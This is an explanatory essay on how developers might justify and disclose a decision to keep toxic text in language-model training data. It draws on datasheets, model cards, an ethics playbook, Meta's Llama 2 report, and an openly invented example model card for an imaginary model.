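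People who are often targets of abuse have to decide whether to object, avoid a product or seek a remedy. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) includes them among the readers of a model card, a one- or two-page summary of a model's uses, performance and risks. But *"Model Cards for Model Reporting" in 2024* (2024) raises the concern that such cards suit practitioners and regulators better than the people a model affects. Ranking Digital Rights recommends publishing a plain-language description alongside the technical one and talking regularly with organisations that represent those people.

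Regulators have to judge whether the safeguards match the risks, and researchers want to know whether the evidence supports the developer's reasons. Both need technical details, including the version of any classifier, because versions can perform very differently. In Mitchell and colleagues' sample model card for Perspective's toxicity classifier, the first version performed poorly on sentences containing words such as "lesbian" and "gay", and the fifth did much better.

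### The Playbook's advice

The *Generative AI Ethics Playbook* by Smith and colleagues aims to help developers make and justify their own choices, starting from the view that people hold different values and that several may be valid. It does not say whether to keep toxic, hateful and violent content, but advises developers to decide how far to change the data to reduce harm and how far to preserve it as they found it. It warns that any choice involves a trade-off, for example between free speech and censorship, and that it is hard to know how much a change will affect performance before making it. A developer that never tried a filter therefore has little basis for saying that filtering would have harmed its model.

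Their example of harm from hateful training data is more about public chatbots than general-purpose models. A chatbot's maker knows roughly who will read its output, but the developer of a general-purpose model does not, so the companies that adapt the model have to make part of the decision.

The Playbook's checklist for datasets asks developers to justify what they exclude or keep. Four of its other items apply directly to toxic text:

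- Fill out a datasheet, a standard set of questions and answers about a dataset.
- Explain how they checked for offensive content, for example with a script or by reading a sample.
- Describe the limitations of their methods, including filtering tools.
- Describe the harms that could result, especially to marginalised groups, and the uses for which the data is safe.

In a later chapter on training, Smith and colleagues ask developers to record what they decided not to do, with the reasons and implications. Leaving a corpus unfiltered is one such decision. They also ask, in the chapter on evaluation, what the developer chose not to measure and why, and in the chapter on deployment, who will monitor the model and how the team will respond to unsafe content in a dataset it has released. In the chapter on model design, they note that a word such as "Nazi" can be offensive in one context and useful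 in another, such as a discussion of history.

The Playbook also cites the finding by Longpre and colleagues that toxicity filtering makes a model worse at identifying toxic text. A developer can cite this finding too, but it is based on models and filters other than the developer's own.

### Datasheets and model cards

Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues proposed the datasheet in *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018), borrowing the idea from the electronics industry, where every component has a sheet describing its properties and recommended uses. They ask dataset creators whether the dataset contains anything offensive, insulting or threatening, how they cleaned it, whether they saved the raw data, which tasks it should not be used for, and how they will publish corrections. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) still uses these questions as its base and adds only a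 few about security.

The datasheet has no question about why a developer left toxic text in its data, and a developer that did no cleaning may skip the remaining questions about cleaning. The datasheet in *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) shows the result. It acknowledges that FineWeb's makers filtered toxic content only by web address and that a "significant number" of toxic documents remain, but it gives neither an amount nor a reason for stopping there.

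*Pile of Law* (2022), which introduces a 256-gigabyte collection of legal text, explains why the text was left unfiltered. Much of the offensive language in it comes from courts describing the facts of a case, and keeping it lets others use the collection to develop filters that take context into account. This explanation is convincing because it follows from the collection's purpose, so the developer of a general web corpus cannot simply give the same reason.

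A model card describes the finished model. Mitchell and colleagues ask developers to include its intended and unsuitable uses, its results for different groups with margins of error, and any decision thresholds and the reasons for them. They also ask for the likely victims of any harm, and how probable and severe that harm would be. If the developer cannot determine these risks, it should note in the card that it considered them and that they remain unknown.

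### Eight things to state

Together, these documents cover much of what a developer that keeps toxic text should publish, though none was written specifically for such a developer. The experiments on filtering suggest the rest of what it should publish.

| What to state | Requested in a source | Inferred from the experiments |
|---|---|---|
| 1. What toxic text the developer kept, and how much | Whether the data is offensive (Gebru and colleagues); how the developer checked (Smith and colleagues) | The amount, the classifier's version and threshold, and its error rate |
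| 2. The purpose of keeping it | A justification for what the developer excludes or keeps (Smith and colleagues) | Whether the intended uses require writing abuse or only recognising it |
| 3. The alternatives tested | Rejected options, with reasons (Smith and colleagues) | A trial of at least one filter |
| 4. The effect on output, recognition and general performance | Results by group, with margins of error (Mitchell and colleagues) | A comparison of models trained with and without the text |
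| 5. Who may be harmed | Victims, likelihood and severity (Mitchell and colleagues) | Harm from filtering as well as from keeping the text |
| 6. The safeguards | Steps taken to reduce risk (Mitchell and colleagues); plans for monitoring (Smith and colleagues) | Whether the safeguards survive fine-tuning |
| 7. Unsuitable uses | Tasks to avoid (Gebru and colleagues; Mitchell and colleagues) | Separate advice for the base model and the tuned version |
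| 8. What would change the decision | Plans for updates and corrections (Gebru and colleagues) | The result that would lead the developer to filter |

For the first item, the developer should give its method as well as a number. Perspective put the toxic share of OpenWebText at 2.1%, while the sentence-level classifier in *What's In My Big Data?* put it at 16.5%. *The Pile* (2021), which describes the 22-source corpus that Longpre and colleagues later used, sets a good example. It compares profanity source by source and explains that the check covered only English sentences because the tool flagged the German word "die", a form of "the".

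Items 3 and 4 are the most expensive because they require training extra models. Small models are enough for a first test, although the results may not carry over to large ones. Anthropic has run a similar test, pretraining pairs of models to measure the effect of filtering out information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

People should rate at least some of the output, because a developer that relies on automatic scores may report differences between groups that human raters don't find. Welbl and colleagues found that after detoxification, automatic toxicity scores were still much higher for continuations of tweets in African American English than of White-aligned tweets, while human raters found similar levels of toxicity.

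Plain wording helps when a developer describes the uses a model is unsuitable for. *Building Trust* (2024) proposes that model cards also list the problems a developer does not intend to fix. Its example begins "This is an LLM with no protections", which would be accurate for many base models.

### Meta's statement about Llama 2

Meta's account of its decision to keep toxic text in Llama 2's corpus is one of the fullest that a large company has published. The table compares it with the eight items.

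| Item | What Touvron and colleagues report | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Amount kept | About 0.2% of English documents, with the classifier, threshold and scoring method | Mostly met, but without an error rate or figures for other languages |
| 2. Purpose | Three reasons, including hate speech detection | Met |
| 3. Alternatives | Models trained on less heavily filtered text needed fewer safety examples | Barely met, with no figures and no description of the filters |
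| 4. Effects | Toxic output before and after tuning | Partly met, with no filtered version for comparison and no test of recognising hate speech |
| 5. Who may be harmed | Toxic output by group; the risk that filtering erases some groups | Mostly met |
| 6. Safeguards | Safety tuning, a guide for developers and sample code for screening inputs and outputs | Mostly met, but with no test of further fine-tuning |
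| 7. Unsuitable uses | Illegal uses, languages other than English, and use of the base model without safety tuning | Mostly met |
| 8. What would change the decision | Nothing | Not met |

Meta explained its reasons well but published little evidence for them. For instance, it said that an unfiltered model could be better at classifying hate speech, but it didn't report whether Llama 2 was better at this.

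The results by group are the most useful part for people who may be targets of abuse. In the largest base model, 32.9% of responses to prompts about Mexicans were toxic, compared with 16.9% for prompts about people with physical disabilities, though differences between the prompts may explain some of the gap. But these figures are in an appendix. Llama 2's model card, which many more people are likely to read, describes the corpus as 2 trillion tokens from publicly available sources and does not mention that Meta kept toxic text.

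Meta says in a figure caption in its report that it chose not to remove toxic data. Even specialists missed this when they went through the report to summarise Meta's data practices for *Dolma*, which describes toxicity as "Not explicitly discussed" and infers that Meta "appears" not to have filtered for it. A developer should put its explanation in the model card, or at least link to it from there.

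Companies that do filter have often disclosed less. *Deep Ignorance* criticizes developers that report filtering their data for safety, saying that none describes its method, how much it removed or precisely how the filter affected the model's capabilities.

### An example of a good explanation

The following explanation is for Tarn-8B, an imaginary open-weight model with 8 billion parameters. All the figures are invented.

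> We removed illegal material from Tarn-8B's training corpus but kept lawful text that is rude or hateful, for companies that moderate comments or study extremism and need a model to recognise abuse but not to write it. Our classifier (version 2.1, threshold 0.5) flagged 1.1% of a million random documents. Our readers judged 180 of 400 flagged documents and 10 of 2,000 unflagged ones to be toxic, so we estimate that about 1% of the corpus is toxic, with a likely range of 0.7% to 1.4%. We trained two small models on the full corpus and two on a version in which harmless text replaced the flagged documents. Given ordinary prompts, the unfiltered models wrote toxic text 2.4% of the time and the filtered ones 1.5%. Shown a toxic comment and a harmless one, the unfiltered models picked out the toxic one 88% of the time and the filtered ones 85%. General performance was the same, within the variation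 between runs. We have not repeated this test at full size. The filter wrongly removed 3% of harmless documents in African American English, compared with 0.6% of harmless documents overall. Keeping the text does harm too. When we changed only the religion named in a prompt, the base model wrote toxic text 5% of the time about Muslims and 2% about Christians. We also offer a tuned version, which wrote toxic text in response to 0.1% of ordinary prompts. That rose to 0.7% after we fine-tuned it on harmless customer-service conversations, so any adapted version should be retested. We cannot enforce safeguards on downloaded copies. The base model's output should be screened before the public sees it, and neither version should be used in products for children or to moderate comments without human review. We have tested only English. We will filter the next version if we find a filter that halves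 toxic output, lowers recognition by less than one point and treats dialects about equally. We will review this decision in a year, and we welcome reports of errors.

In a million continuations of ordinary prompts, the small unfiltered models would write about 9,000 more toxic texts than the filtered ones. Some readers will think a three-point gain in recognizing toxic text doesn't justify that increase. A company building a moderation tool has a reason to try this model, but one building a homework tutor can see that it should choose another.

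A much shorter explanation, such as "We did not filter our data for toxicity because filtering harms performance," leaves out which filter the developer means, what kind of performance it harms and by how much. In Longpre and colleagues' experiments, quality filters improved question answering, and toxicity filters caused losses that depended on the threshold. For Tarn-8B, the claim would be true of recognition but not of general performance. The short explanation also omits the drawbacks of keeping the text, so nobody could use it to decide whether the model is safe enough for a particular product.

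### Objections to disclosure

A developer that worries an explanation would help people produce abuse can leave out the details that could help them most, such as a list of the most hateful sources, prompts that reliably provoke abuse, or the exact label that makes a model write it, and still cover all eight items. Saying that an open-weight model can write abuse reveals little, because anyone who downloads the model can find out within minutes. Publishing a filter's threshold could also help someone get hateful pages past it, but that matters less to a developer that keeps such pages anyway.

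Trade secrets are a more serious concern. Gebru and colleagues acknowledge that a datasheet may reveal proprietary information or create legal risk. They think the benefits outweigh the drawbacks, but they are arguing for their own proposal. Mitchell and colleagues do not expect companies to reveal proprietary training methods. When a company cannot describe its data in detail, they ask for basic information about how groups are represented and what biases are likely. Most of the eight items need only totals, test results and reasons, not a list of sources or instructions for rebuilding the corpus. Anthropic, for example, published how well its weapons filter performed (an F1 score of 0.94) without publishing its corpus. The legal risk is harder to avoid, because plaintiffs may quote a company's admission that it kept hateful text. A developer could give the most sensitive details only to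 regulators, but affected groups and outside researchers could not then check them.

The explanation could also become a formality. Gebru and colleagues saw signs of this when they tested their questions on product teams. The teams tended to avoid the legal and ethical questions when these were grouped together. Gebru and colleagues spread those questions through the datasheet and reworded others to discourage yes-or-no answers. They also oppose automating the process, because they want developers to think about their choices while there is still time to change them. *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026) explored using a language model to write model cards, including the section on unsuitable uses. A language model could easily write a fluent explanation for a decision that nobody had thought about.

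Publicity may not be enough to prevent this. In Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), Rishi Bommasani hoped that comparing companies would motivate them to be more open. The index's average score rose in 2024 but fell most of the way back in 2025, partly because the index had become stricter. Mitchell and colleagues admit that a model card is only as reliable as the people who write it, and also recommend outside audits.

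A developer can make its explanation easier to audit by publishing the small models from its trials, so that others can repeat the tests. It can also invite corrections, as Biderman, Bicheno and Gao (2022) did in *Datasheet for the Pile* by offering to add other researchers' findings. Item 8 is probably the hardest to treat as a formality, because once a developer names the result that would change its mind, critics can test for it.
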